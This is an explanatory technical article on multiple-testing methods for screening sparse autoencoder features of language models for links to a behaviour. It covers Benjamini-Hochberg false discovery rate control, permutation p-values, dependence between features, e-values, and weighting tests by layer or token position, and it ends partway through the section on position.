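# Screening language-model features for links to a behaviour: false discovery control and weights by layer, position or activation magnitude

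## Background: features, behaviours and the problem of many tests

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained model turns its input into its output. Researchers often want to find the few internal components related to one behaviour, such as refusing a request or deceiving a user. They usually screen for these by running labelled prompts through the model, testing every candidate component for a link to the label, and keeping the ones with the strongest links. There are thousands and sometimes millions of candidates, so some will look linked by chance alone.

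Geneticists and medical researchers also face the problem of many tests, and many of them handle it with a rule that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. Later versions of the rule let a researcher favour some candidates over others, such as features in a layer where links seem likely. No published screen of language-model features appears to have used such a version. Whether it would be sound depends on theorems about the rule and experimental findings about the features.

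### Neurons, layers and features

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and represents every token as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the current list and adds the result to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Each value in the residual stream belongs to one layer and one position, which is the token's place in the text.

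Neurons, the individual units in a layer, are awkward to screen because one neuron often responds to unrelated contexts. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual hypothesis that a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions by encoding them as overlapping directions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to pull those directions apart. It takes the list of numbers x at one token and computes two things:

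f(x) = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f(x) + b_dec

The code f(x) is much longer than x and consists almost entirely of zeros (the function σ removes negative and, in some designs, small values). The second line rebuilds x as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt x̂ and the number of non-zero entries in the code. Each entry of the code is a feature, its value at a token is the feature's activation, and the matching column of W_dec is the feature's direction. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, prefer "latent", to distinguish the learned unit from the human concept it may or may not match. Most papers use "feature" for this unit of the fitted dictionary, but training does not guarantee that it corresponds to a single idea.

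The dictionaries are large. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) uses an SAE of a common small size, which turns the 2,560 numbers at layer 12 of Google's Gemma 3 4B model into 16,384 features. McDougall and colleagues supply dictionaries of that size and dictionaries of about 260,000 features for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, as well as dictionaries of about a million features for selected layers. Alibaba's Qwen Team released a similar collection for its own models as *Qwen-Scope* (2026). Its SAEs for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B have about 64,000 features each, so a search across all layers of that mid-sized model has more than two million candidates.

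### A basic screen, step by step

The Qwen Team's search for features linked to toxic text is a very simple screen. For English, the team used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and held back another 1,000 for evaluation. It ran each text through the model and encoded the residual stream with each layer's SAE, which gives one activation for every combination of text, token and feature. The team then reduced each feature's activations across tokens to a single value per text, a step called pooling. It counted a feature as firing on a text if its activation was above zero at any token. For each feature, the team subtracted the share of clean texts on which it fires from the share of toxic ones. It ranked the features by this difference and kept between one and ten at each layer. A rule that flags a text whenever any selected feature fires had an F1 score above 0.90 on the held-back English texts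 at the best layer. F1 has a maximum of 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

How a feature's activations are pooled across tokens determines which links the screen tests. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, take the largest activation over a span of tokens, separately for six positions in multiple-choice prompts, including the question, the block of answer options and the final token. A feature can be linked to wrong answers at one position but not another. Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, records only whether a feature fires anywhere in a text, arguing that the meaning of an activation's size is not yet well understood. That concern also applies to using activation magnitude to guide the search.

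Pooling can also create spurious links, because a feature has more chances to fire on a long text than on a short one. If the toxic texts in a sample are longer than the others, a feature's maximum activation over tokens will tend to be higher on them even if the feature has nothing to do with toxicity.

Researchers also use different statistics, such as correlations or differences in mean activation. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) rescales each feature before taking the difference, so that features with large activations do not dominate the ranking. Any of these scores will place some features at the top, even if none is linked to the behaviour. The Qwen Team tests its selected features on held-back texts, but it tests them together as a classifier, which can perform well even if a few of the features are useless. *Falsehood and Impossibility*, which picks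 features by comparing class averages, states that it reports no p-values and that the selection is exploratory.

### From a score to a p-value

Each statistical test in a screen starts from the null hypothesis that a given feature has no link to the behaviour. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. For a feature with no link, called a null feature, a valid p-value falls below any threshold t with probability at most t.

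Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran a complete screen of this kind on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Their task gives the model a sentence in which, say, John and Mary go to a shop and John hands a drink to someone; the right completion is "Mary". The model failed on 61 of 300 prompts. For each of 24,576 features at layer 8, Moghadasi and Ghaderi averaged the activation over the last three tokens and computed Welch's t-statistic:

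t = (mean on failures − mean on successes) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

The s terms are the standard deviations in the two groups, and the n terms are the numbers of prompts, 61 and 239. The statistic is the gap between the groups divided by the standard error of that gap, and comparing it with a standard distribution gives a p-value.

A p-value below 0.05 is mild evidence of a link when only one feature is tested, but it is close to worthless when a whole dictionary is screened. Suppose that none of 16,384 features has any link to the behaviour and that each p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. The expected number below 0.05 is 16,384 × 0.05, or about 819. Dependence between features does not change this average, because expected values add up regardless, but it does affect the spread around it. If many features rise and fall together, one sample of prompts may give very few false hits and the next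 may give thousands.

### Which error to limit

The older approach limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false hit in the whole search. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) puts that probability at about 0.64 for 20 independent tests at 0.05 without correction. The Bonferroni correction reduces it by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For 16,384 features the threshold becomes roughly 0.000003, which a feature with a real but modest link will rarely reach. In Carlson's comparison of 1,033 survey answers across 12,005 features, a family-wise limit of 5 per cent left two discoveries. Relaxing the criterion to a 5 per cent chance of five or more false hits raised the count to eleven, but four of those could be false under the looser guarantee.

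Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. If a screen selects R features and V of them are null, the false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R, or zero if the screen selects nothing. The FDR is the expected value of the FDP over repetitions of the study.

Nobody can compute the FDP of a list without knowing which features are null. The FDR is the average FDP of the procedure over repeated studies, so a procedure that returns nothing in nine studies out of ten and only null features in the tenth has an FDR of 0.10. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that no useful procedure could cap the FDP in every study, because when every hypothesis is null, even one selection makes the FDP 1.

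Benjamini and Hochberg argue that the FDR, the looser standard, is right for a screen, because a screen is meant to pass many good candidates to a second, confirmatory stage, and the harm comes from too large a share of false leads. Moghadasi and Ghaderi instead chose the Holm correction, which limits the family-wise error rate as Bonferroni does but is somewhat more powerful. They planned to read every selected feature against its published description, and thought this called for stricter evidence about each one. 146 features survived the correction, which suggests that a strict standard need not eliminate every feature when effects are large. The FDR seems the better fit where follow-up is automatic and takes little effort, and the family-wise rate where each feature will be treated as a finding in its own right.

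### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) takes m p-values and a target rate q. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, and selects the features with the k smallest p-values.

This example uses ten features, five from layer A and five from layer B, with q = 0.10. The p-values in layer A are 0.004, 0.018, 0.034, 0.055 and 0.60. Those in layer B are 0.019, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90. With m = 10 tests, the threshold line rises by q/m = 0.01 at each rank.

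| Rank k | Layer | p-value | kq/m | At or below the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.004 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | A | 0.018 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | B | 0.019 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | A | 0.034 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | A | 0.055 | 0.05 | no |
| 6 | B | 0.30 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 | B | 0.45 | 0.07 | no |
| 8 | A | 0.60 | 0.08 | no |
| 9 | B | 0.70 | 0.09 | no |
| 10 | B | 0.90 | 0.10 | no |

The largest rank that passes is 4, so BH selects four features, three from A and one from B. Bonferroni at the same level would compare every p-value with 0.01 and select only the first-ranked feature.

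BH selects every p-value up to the largest rank that passes, including any that miss their own thresholds. If the second and third p-values had both been 0.025, the second would have missed its threshold of 0.02, but BH would still have selected it because the fourth passes.

Benjamini and Hochberg also describe the rule in a second way, which explains where the line comes from. If a researcher selects every feature with a p-value up to a cutoff c, at most mc null features should be selected on average, so mc divided by the number selected is a cautious estimate of the false share. BH picks the cutoff that selects the most features while keeping this estimate at or below q. At a cutoff of 0.034 the estimate is 0.34/4, or 0.085. At 0.055 it is 0.55/5, or 0.11, which is too high. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the procedure keeps the FDR at or below q when the tests are independent.

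The feature that just misses is in layer A, where four of five p-values are below 0.06, compared with one of five in layer B. BH ignores layers, so the same four p-values would pass if the layer labels were shuffled. A weighted search gives each feature a non-negative weight, with the weights averaging one, and applies BH to each p-value divided by its weight. Features in a favoured layer then need less evidence to pass, while features elsewhere need more.

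### Three questions for the evidence

With SAE features, the p-values may not be valid, and BH may not limit the FDR when it runs on them. A feature that fires on only three of 300 prompts provides very little information for a t-test. Prompts built from a template are also not independent draws. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's set, 45 prompts share the phrase "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of them, so these prompts are closer to one observation of an unusual object than to 45 independent observations. The tests also depend on each other, since every feature's p-value comes from the same prompts. Carlson expected this dependence to be too complicated for methods that assume independence or a specific form of dependence, and built a different procedure.

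The next question is whether layer, position or activation magnitude can set the weights. Statisticians call such side information a covariate. Ignatiadis and Huber (2017), in *Covariate powered cross-weighted multiple testing*, require that a null feature's p-value be independent of its covariate, and that the covariate be informative about where real links are or how easily a test can detect them. The three candidates differ on this. A feature's layer is fixed before any prompt runs. Position is a covariate only if each test concerns a feature at a stated position, such as the final token. Magnitude is calculated from the same activations that enter the test. When the researcher chooses the weights also matters, because someone who sees the small p-values in layer A above and then favours layer A has used the same numbers twice.

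Finally, the FDR guarantee covers the list as BH returned it, but researchers usually drop the features that make no sense and write up the rest, so the guarantee may not hold for the features they report. A feature that passes the statistical tests can also mislead. The strongest correlate of failure in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's screen fired on the word "keys", and removing it did not restore the model's accuracy. It would still be a true discovery under BH, because its link to failure in those prompts is real. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) describe the general problem that researchers find features by how activations vary with a behaviour, and then use them to change the behaviour, by ablation (removing a feature's contribution) or steering (adding a multiple of its direction). A p-value for the association does not test whether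 intervening on the feature changes the behaviour.

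## Proofs about the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure when features share prompts

BH limits the FDR if each null feature has a valid p-value and the p-values do not depend on each other in certain harmful ways. A suitable test usually gives valid p-values, but dependence is harder to deal with because every feature's score comes from the same prompts.

### Prompts, not tokens, as observations

A behaviour label usually belongs to a whole prompt, while a feature has an activation at every token. Testing tokens as separate observations gives 15,000 activations per feature from 300 prompts of 50 tokens, but these are not independent, because tokens in the same prompt share a subject, a style and a label. If every pair of activations within a prompt has correlation r, the variance of their mean over n tokens is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be under independence. For n = 50 and r = 0.2, it is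 10.8 times as large. A t-statistic that ignores this correlation has a standard deviation about 3.3 times too large, and more than half of all null features would have p-values below 0.05.

Carlson avoids this by treating whole texts as the independent draws. Even a whole text is too small a unit for templated prompts such as Moghadasi and Ghaderi's, so a researcher could count each object as one observation. The researcher could instead compare failures with successes only among prompts that share an object, but the 45 prompts about "the keys" include only three successes.

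### Why t-tests fail on sparse features

A t-test assumes that the average in each group is roughly normally distributed. This approximation is poor when a feature is zero on nearly every prompt, and the error can be very large at the tiny p-values that matter in a screen.

With the same split of 61 failures and 239 successes, a null feature that fires on 20 prompts has a probability of about 0.009 of firing only on successes, because most prompts are successes. Its activation is then zero on every failure, so Welch's formula treats the failure mean as known exactly. If the activation is also the same on all 20 successes, the p-value is about 0.000005. Among 1,000 such null features, around nine would have this p-value by chance. BH with q = 0.05 and 16,384 features would select all nine, since its ninth threshold is 0.000027.

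The test can also be too cautious. If a feature fires on only three prompts and all three are failures, the probability of this under the null hypothesis is about 0.008, but the t-test gives a p-value of 0.08. Carlson recommends dropping features that never fire in the sample. The theory behind Carlson's procedure assumes that each remaining feature varies by more than some fixed amount, which may not hold for features that fire on only a handful of texts.

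### Label permutation and its cost

A permutation test replaces the normal approximation with a direct count. The researcher computes a feature's score, shuffles the labels among the prompts, and computes the score again. If b of N shuffles give a score at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(N + 1)

The test assumes that, under the null hypothesis, activations are drawn independently from the same distribution, regardless of label. For the feature that fired on 20 successes, it would give a p-value of about 0.009.

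The added one counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that this is what makes the test exact. Without it, the p-value can be zero. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene differed between the groups, about 30 would have a p-value of zero, and no correction could remove them because zero is below every threshold. With the same number of shuffles, a dictionary of 16,384 features would produce about 16 p-values of zero.

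A permutation test responds to any difference between the two sets of prompts, so it does not remove the spurious links that come from text length. Shuffling labels only among texts of similar length would remove those links.

The main drawback is the number of shuffles required. With 16,384 features and q = 0.05, a feature that is the only discovery has to meet the Bonferroni threshold of about 3 in a million. That takes about 328,000 shuffles, even if no shuffled score matches the real one. If 100 features tie at the smallest possible p-value, BH compares them with its hundredth threshold, and about 3,300 shuffles are enough. Fischer, Barry and Ramdas (2024), in *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values*, point out that researchers have to plan for the lone discovery, so the total work grows with the square of the number of tests. For the roughly two million features across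 all layers of Qwen3-8B, each feature would need more than 40 million shuffles.

For one layer, this takes less computation than it might seem, because the shuffles reuse stored activations and the language model runs only once per prompt. Fischer and colleagues also reduce the work by shuffling one step at a time and stopping early. Their simplest version drops a feature after a fixed number of shuffles have matched or beaten its real score. If that number is ten and half of all shuffles match or beat a feature's score, the feature is dropped after about 20 shuffles, which leaves the long runs for promising features.

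More shuffles cannot make up for too little data. With ten prompts that show the behaviour and ten that don't, the labels can be arranged in only 184,756 ways, so no p-value can be below about 5 in a million, which is too high for a lone discovery. Sparse features have a similar limit in larger samples. If 61 of 300 prompts are failures, a feature scored only as firing or not firing would have to fire on at least eight prompts, all of them failures, to be a lone discovery.

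### Where the proof uses independence

Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, gives a short proof that shows where dependence can undermine control of the false discovery rate. For a null feature i, let Rᵢ be the number of features BH would select if that feature's p-value were zero. BH selects feature i exactly when pᵢ ≤ qRᵢ/m, and it then selects Rᵢ features in total.

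If pᵢ is independent of the other p-values, it is also independent of Rᵢ. For any given Rᵢ, the probability of selecting feature i is therefore at most qRᵢ/m. Selecting it adds 1/Rᵢ to the FDP, so its expected contribution is at most

(1/Rᵢ) × (qRᵢ/m) = q/m

Adding this up over the m₀ null features gives an FDR of at most q × m₀/m, which is never more than q.

Under dependence, the proof can no longer assume that pᵢ has the same distribution given Rᵢ as it does unconditionally. The FDR rises if null features tend to have small p-values in studies where BH selects few features, because each false selection then makes up a larger share of the list.

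SAE features are not independent in this sense. When a researcher shuffles the labels, the correlation between two features' differences in means equals the correlation between their activations across prompts. Features that fire on the same prompts therefore have correlated scores, even if neither is linked to the behaviour. Because this correlation depends only on the activations, a researcher can measure it without the real labels.

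### Positive regression dependence

Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved in 2001 that BH keeps the same guarantee under a weaker condition, positive regression dependence on the subset of null features (PRDS). The definition uses increasing sets of p-values, meaning sets that still contain a list of p-values after any of its entries go up. PRDS holds if, for every null feature i and every increasing set A, the probability

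P(the p-values lie in A, given that pᵢ ≤ x)

never falls as x rises. Roughly, a small p-value at a null feature must not make large p-values elsewhere more likely. If it instead goes along with small p-values elsewhere, BH tends to select a longer list, and one false selection matters less.

Lei (2026) states in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* that PRDS holds when the scores are jointly normal, the tests are one-sided, and no null feature has a negative correlation with any other feature. For example, a one-sided test would check only whether a feature fires more on deceptive prompts.

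SAE features are unlikely to satisfy this. Training keeps the code sparse, so one feature may fire in place of another with a similar meaning. Features for French and Chinese text will also rarely fire on the same prompt. If two features each fire on a share f of prompts and never together, their correlation is −f/(1 − f). This is −0.01 for features that fire on 1 per cent of prompts, but −0.43 for features that fire on 30 per cent. Negative dependence is therefore mainly a concern for common features.

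With two-sided tests, PRDS can fail even without negative correlations. Suppose a null feature's score is positively correlated with that of a linked feature, which usually fires more on deceptive prompts. When the null feature's score is unusually high, the linked feature's score tends to be high too, which makes its p-value smaller. When the null feature's score is unusually low, the linked feature's score tends to fall and its p-value to grow. The null feature's p-value is small in both cases, so PRDS can fail. Carlson declined to assume PRDS, among other conditions, for SAE features.

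### What BH guarantees without that condition

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that, under any dependence between the p-values, the FDR of BH is at most q × m₀/m multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. The sum is about 10.3 for 16,384 features. Dividing q by this sum restores the guarantee, but it reduces a target of 0.05 to 0.0049. The number of shuffles needed for a lone discovery then rises to about 3.4 million. In the earlier example with ten features and q = 0.10, the sum is 2.93, and the corrected procedure would select none of the four features that BH selects.

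*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) proves that two-sided tests with normal scores need this correction under some correlations, contrary to what many statisticians believed. The proof uses an example that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. In it, 96 per cent of the hypotheses are null, and one shared random factor pushes the null scores in one direction and the real signals in the other. At q = 0.01, the FDR is above 0.0104 for any large enough number of tests.

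That excess is small, but Lei found examples with a larger one at every q. At q = 0.05, the FDR in these examples can approach 0.063 for two-sided tests and 0.081 for one-sided tests. The one-sided examples require negative correlations between null and linked hypotheses, which features that displace each other could produce.

Wei (2026) proved an upper bound on the FDR in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*. Let u = e × q × m₀/m, where e is about 2.718. If the null scores are jointly normal, the tests are two-sided and u is below 1, the FDR is at most u(1 + log(1/u)), however many tests there are and however they are correlated. The following table compares the results for 16,384 features at q = 0.05, assuming nearly all features are null.

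| Dependence between tests | FDR of uncorrected BH |
|---|---|
| Independent, or PRDS | at most 0.05 |
| Normal scores, two-sided, worst examples from Lei | up to about 0.063 |
| Normal scores, one-sided, worst examples from Lei | up to about 0.081 |
| Normal null scores, two-sided, any correlation (Wei) | at most 0.41 |
| Any dependence (Benjamini and Yekutieli) | at most 0.51 |

To guarantee an FDR of 0.05 in a screen of this size, a researcher would have to run BH at about q = 0.0032 under the new bound, which is stricter than the 0.0049 under the older correction. The new bound becomes the better choice only with millions of features. It also assumes normal scores, which rules out very sparse features. Still, the gap between 0.063 and 0.41 is wide, and the true worst case for normal scores may be close to the examples.

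Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, looked for the weakest condition under which the proof works. The condition uses the ratio of the number of null features that BH selects to the number that would fall below the same cutoff on average if null p-values were uniform. Over repeated studies, this ratio must average at most one. This is much weaker than PRDS, which restricts every combination of p-values. However, multiplying the ratio by q × m₀/m gives the FDP, so for BH the condition restates the result to be proved. Nobody can check it from one real screen, but researchers can measure the ratio in simulations where they know which features are null.

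### E-values and the e-BH procedure

Another approach is to measure evidence with e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most one, so a large e-value is evidence against the null. It is like the payoff of a one-dollar bet against the null that would not make money on average if the null were true.

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced e-BH, a version of BH for e-values. It sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(kq), and selects the features with the k largest e-values. With 16,384 features and q = 0.05, a single discovery requires an e-value of about 328,000, while 100 discoveries require e-values of at least 3,277 each.

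The e-BH procedure limits the FDR under any dependence. If it selects R features, each has an e-value of at least m/(qR), so 1/R is at most qE/m for a selected feature with e-value E. The FDP is the sum of 1/R over the selected null features, so it is at most q/m times the sum of the e-values of all null features. Each of these m₀ e-values has an expected value of at most one, so the FDR is at most q × m₀/m. Correlations between features do not change this bound because they do not affect a sum of expected values. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that the null e-values only need expected values that add up to no more than m, so some can exceed one if others are below one.

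Large enough e-values are hard to get. Wang and Ramdas give p^(−1/2) − 1 as a simple way to convert a p-value into an e-value, but this turns a p-value of 3 in a million into an e-value of only about 570. A feature would need a p-value of about 1 in 100 billion to be the only discovery, which is too small for a permutation test to produce. Wang and Ramdas say that e-BH will usually make fewer discoveries than BH if the e-values are just converted p-values.

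Wang and Ramdas also describe an all-or-nothing conversion, which is more useful for feature screens. It gives an e-value of 1/c if the p-value is at most c and zero otherwise. Suppose a researcher has no use for a list of fewer than 100 features and sets c to BH's hundredth threshold, 0.0003. Then e-BH selects every feature with a p-value of at most c if there are at least 100 of them, and nothing otherwise. This keeps the FDR at or below 0.05 under any dependence, without correcting q, and needs only about 3,300 shuffles. The researcher must choose the minimum of 100 without looking at the p-values. In the ten-feature example with q = 0.10, a minimum of four would return the same four features as BH, but a minimum of five would return none.

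E-values can also improve BH. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives a general way to build FDR procedures from e-values for groups of hypotheses, and Goeman used it to construct "closed BH", which never selects fewer hypotheses than BH. Closed BH needs PRDS or a weaker condition like the one above, so it does not solve the dependence problem. On a set of 7,128 genes, closed BH made 1,275 discoveries at q = 0.05, compared with 1,249 for BH. The gains are largest when many hypotheses are false, so a screen with only a few linked features would probably gain less.

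### Average error and the error in one study

*Multiple testing* (2026) notes that keeping the FDR below 0.05 is a weaker guarantee than keeping the FDP below 0.05 with high probability, because the FDR is the average of the FDP. The difference between these guarantees is much larger when features are correlated.

Suppose a dictionary of 16,384 features contains 100 features with very strong links to the behaviour and 500 null features that are near-copies of each other and share one p-value. Assume that no other feature comes close to selection. At q = 0.05, BH selects all 500 copies if their shared p-value is at most 0.0018. This happens in about one study in 550, and five-sixths of the list is then false. In all other studies the list contains no false discoveries. The FDR is only 0.0015 because it averages over all studies, but a researcher with an unlucky sample of prompts still gets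 a mostly false list.

Smaller correlations spread across many features have a similar effect. In *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, Sun (2026) calculated this effect for two-sided tests with normal scores. When the typical size of the correlations is about 0.1, the average FDP moves by only about 1 per cent of its nominal value, but its standard deviation across studies is about 60 per cent of that value. The average is stable because a sample that produces extra false discoveries usually produces more discoveries overall, which partly offsets the rise in the FDP.

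Sun also tested BH on 1,000 data sets that had the real correlations among 10,000 human genes, with artificial signals in about a tenth of the genes. The average FDP was 0.080, below the limit of q = 0.10. But the average was 0.27 in the fifth of data sets with the highest FDPs and 0.015 in the fifth with the lowest.

These results may be too optimistic for SAE features. Sun's formulas apply when BH selects a sizeable share of all hypotheses, whereas a feature screen usually looks for a few features among thousands. The simulations also assigned signals to genes at random, which excludes the pattern in Dobriban's example. Sun found that the excess in that example comes entirely from the 6 per cent of cases in which the shared factor is unusually high. In those cases, the null scores move away from zero and the real signals shrink. Prompt length might have the same effect in a feature screen.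 If the sampled deceptive prompts happened to be long, features that respond to length would have larger scores, while averaging over more tokens could dilute the score of a feature that fires only on the deceptive words.

Sun estimated the FDP of individual lists with a method called cashr, which fits the actual spread of the null scores in one data set instead of assuming that it matches the theoretical spread. Across the 1,000 gene data sets, the estimated FDP had a correlation of 0.96 with the true FDP, though it was somewhat too high on average. In a well-known leukaemia data set, BH selected 1,579 genes at q = 0.10, and the estimated FDP was 0.54.

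A feature screen that uses permutation tests already has the data for a rougher check. If the researcher applies each shuffle to all features at once, every shuffle produces a full set of null scores that keeps the features' real correlations. The researcher can count how many features have p-values below BH's cutoff in each shuffle. If the count is usually five but exceeds 200 in one shuffle out of 20, a list of 250 features could be almost entirely real or mostly false.

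## Proofs about weights, applied to layer, position and activation magnitude

Weighted BH limits the false discovery rate as long as the researcher sets the weights without using the p-values that the weights will divide. Weights based on a feature's layer can easily meet this condition. Position and activation magnitude are riskier, because a researcher can measure them in ways that make the weights depend on the behaviour labels.

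### Weighted BH and its proof

Genovese, Roeder and Wasserman (2006) proposed weighted BH in *False discovery control with p-value weighting*. The method divides each p-value pᵢ by its weight wᵢ, with the weights averaging one, and then applies BH to the results. If a weight is zero, Wei treats the divided p-value as infinite, so the feature can never pass.

The short proof for BH needs only one change. Let Rᵢ again be the number of features the procedure would select if the p-value of null feature i were zero. Weighted BH selects feature i exactly when pᵢ ≤ qwᵢRᵢ/m. If pᵢ is independent of the other p-values and of the weights, the feature's expected contribution to the FDP is at most

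(1/Rᵢ) × (qwᵢRᵢ/m) = qwᵢ/m

Adding this up over the null features gives

FDR ≤ q × (total weight on null features)/m

Genovese and colleagues describe the weights as a guess made before seeing the p-values. They prove that for independent p-values the FDR is at most q however bad the guess is, because the weights add up to m. A good guess moves weight from null features to linked ones, which lowers the FDR below q.

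Dependence between features remains a problem. Blanchard and Roquain (2008), in *Two simple sufficient conditions for FDR control*, extend the bound to p-values that satisfy PRDS, but the p-values for SAE features probably do not. For normal scores with any correlations, Wei's bound depends on the weights only through the total weight on null features. If nearly all features are null, that total stays close to m, so weighting hardly changes the worst-case bound.

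Weights can still make it more likely that a study selects mostly null features. In the earlier example of 500 null features that are near-copies of each other, BH selected all 500 in about one study in 550. If the copies have a weight of 6.7 because they are in a favoured layer, this happens in about one study in 80, although the FDR is still only about 0.01.

### Good weights, bad weights and large weights

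The table shows what weighted BH selects in the ten-feature example with q = 0.10. The first row is plain BH.

| Weight in A | Weight in B | Selected from A | Selected from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.004, 0.018, 0.034 | 0.019 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.004, 0.018, 0.034, 0.055 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.004, 0.018, 0.034, 0.055 | 0.019 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.004, 0.018 | 0.019 |

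With weights of 1.8 for layer A and 0.2 for layer B, the p-value of 0.055 in layer A becomes 0.031, which is below the fourth threshold of 0.04. The p-value of 0.019 in layer B becomes 0.095, which is above the fifth threshold of 0.05. The list still has four features, but a weaker one from A has replaced the one from B. Reversing the weights leaves two features. Milder weights of 1.2 and 0.8 add the extra feature from A and keep the one from B.

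A researcher who tried all five rows and reported the longest list would be using the p-values to set the weights. Roeder and Wasserman (2009), in *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, warn that choosing weights to maximise discoveries can inflate the error rate. In their simulations, which used independent test statistics, the inflation was small when they searched over only one or two settings.

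How much a wrong guess lowers the chance of detecting a feature depends mostly on how many features the researcher favours. Suppose a screen covers 16,384 features in each of 36 layers, with q = 0.05. Take a feature whose one-sided normal score has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the threshold for a lone discovery. The next table shows how this chance changes if the researcher gives some layers ten times the weight of the others.

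| Favoured layers | Weight in favoured layers | Chance in favoured layers | Weight elsewhere | Chance elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 | 50% |
| 2 of 36 | 6.67 | 64% | 0.67 | 47% |
| 18 of 36 | 1.82 | 54% | 0.18 | 38% |

Favouring two layers reduces power only slightly elsewhere, because the extra weight is drawn from 34 other layers. Favouring half of the layers gives a small gain in power in that half and a large loss in the other. Roeder and Wasserman prove more generally that a few large weights add a lot of power when they are right and lose little when they are wrong, provided the smallest weight stays close to one. In a synthetic genome with 100,000 tests and 20 real links, Bonferroni found two links. Giving 5 per cent of the tests ten times the weight of the rest, based on a separate simulated study, raised this to five.

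Weights also affect what a researcher can conclude from the list of discoveries. Roeder and Wasserman describe a study of nicotine dependence that gave variants in one class of receptor genes ten times the weight of other variants. That class held 15 per cent of the variants tested but 78 per cent of the 39 discoveries, partly because of the weights. Similarly, if a researcher gives the middle layers more weight and most of the selected features come from those layers, the list is poor evidence that the behaviour is located there.

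### Filters are weights of zero

Many researchers drop some features before testing, for example by screening only one layer. This is weighted BH with a weight of zero for the dropped features. If M of m features remain, each gets a weight of m/M, and the condition that p/(m/M) is at most kq/m simplifies to

p ≤ kq/M

This is the same as applying BH to the M remaining features. In the ten-feature example, screening only layer A gives thresholds of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, and selects the same four features that weights of 1.8 and 0.2 select.

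A one-layer screen is therefore valid if the researcher picks the layer in advance, but not if they run BH in all 36 layers and report only the layer with the longest list. Suppose no feature has a link to the behaviour and all the tests are independent. BH selects at least one feature in any given layer with probability 0.05, so in 84 per cent of studies at least one layer produces a list, made up entirely of false discoveries. Correlations between layers would lower that figure, but it would still be well above 5 per cent.

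van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010), in *Filtering, FDR and power*, give a useful condition for filters. The correction is biased unless the filter removes null variables with equal probability across the whole range of p-values. A filter that mostly removes null features with large p-values leaves a set in which small p-values are too common, and BH then underestimates how many of them are false.

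### Layer as a covariate

The same condition applies to any covariate used to set weights. At every value of the covariate, null features must produce small p-values no more often than a valid test allows. Layer is fixed in advance, so it meets this condition if the test is valid in every layer.

A t-test may not give accurate p-values in every layer, because it fails on very sparse features, and SAEs at different layers may differ in how sparse their features are. Suppose small p-values are three times as common as they should be among null features in layer A, but as common as they should be in layer B. If the layers are the same size, the tests are independent and nearly all features are null, unweighted BH can have an FDR of up to 2q. With weights of 1.8 for layer A and 0.2 for layer B, the limit rises to (1.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1)q/2, or 2.8q. Weights learned from the data could be worse still,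 because the extra small p-values in layer A look just like real links.

A permutation test avoids this. Researchers who prefer a faster test can check it by shuffling the labels many times and counting p-values layer by layer. Across the shuffles, about 1 per cent of the p-values in each layer should be below 0.01. The check is most useful at the much smaller p-values that determine which features pass the screen, but it needs many more shuffles there.

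### Position as a covariate

Position can be treated like layer if each test concerns a feature at a stated position. Testing each feature at Nourbakhsh and colleagues' six positions in multiple-choice prompts would multiply the number of tests by six. A researcher could give more weight to tests at the final token, but the weights must average one over all the tests.

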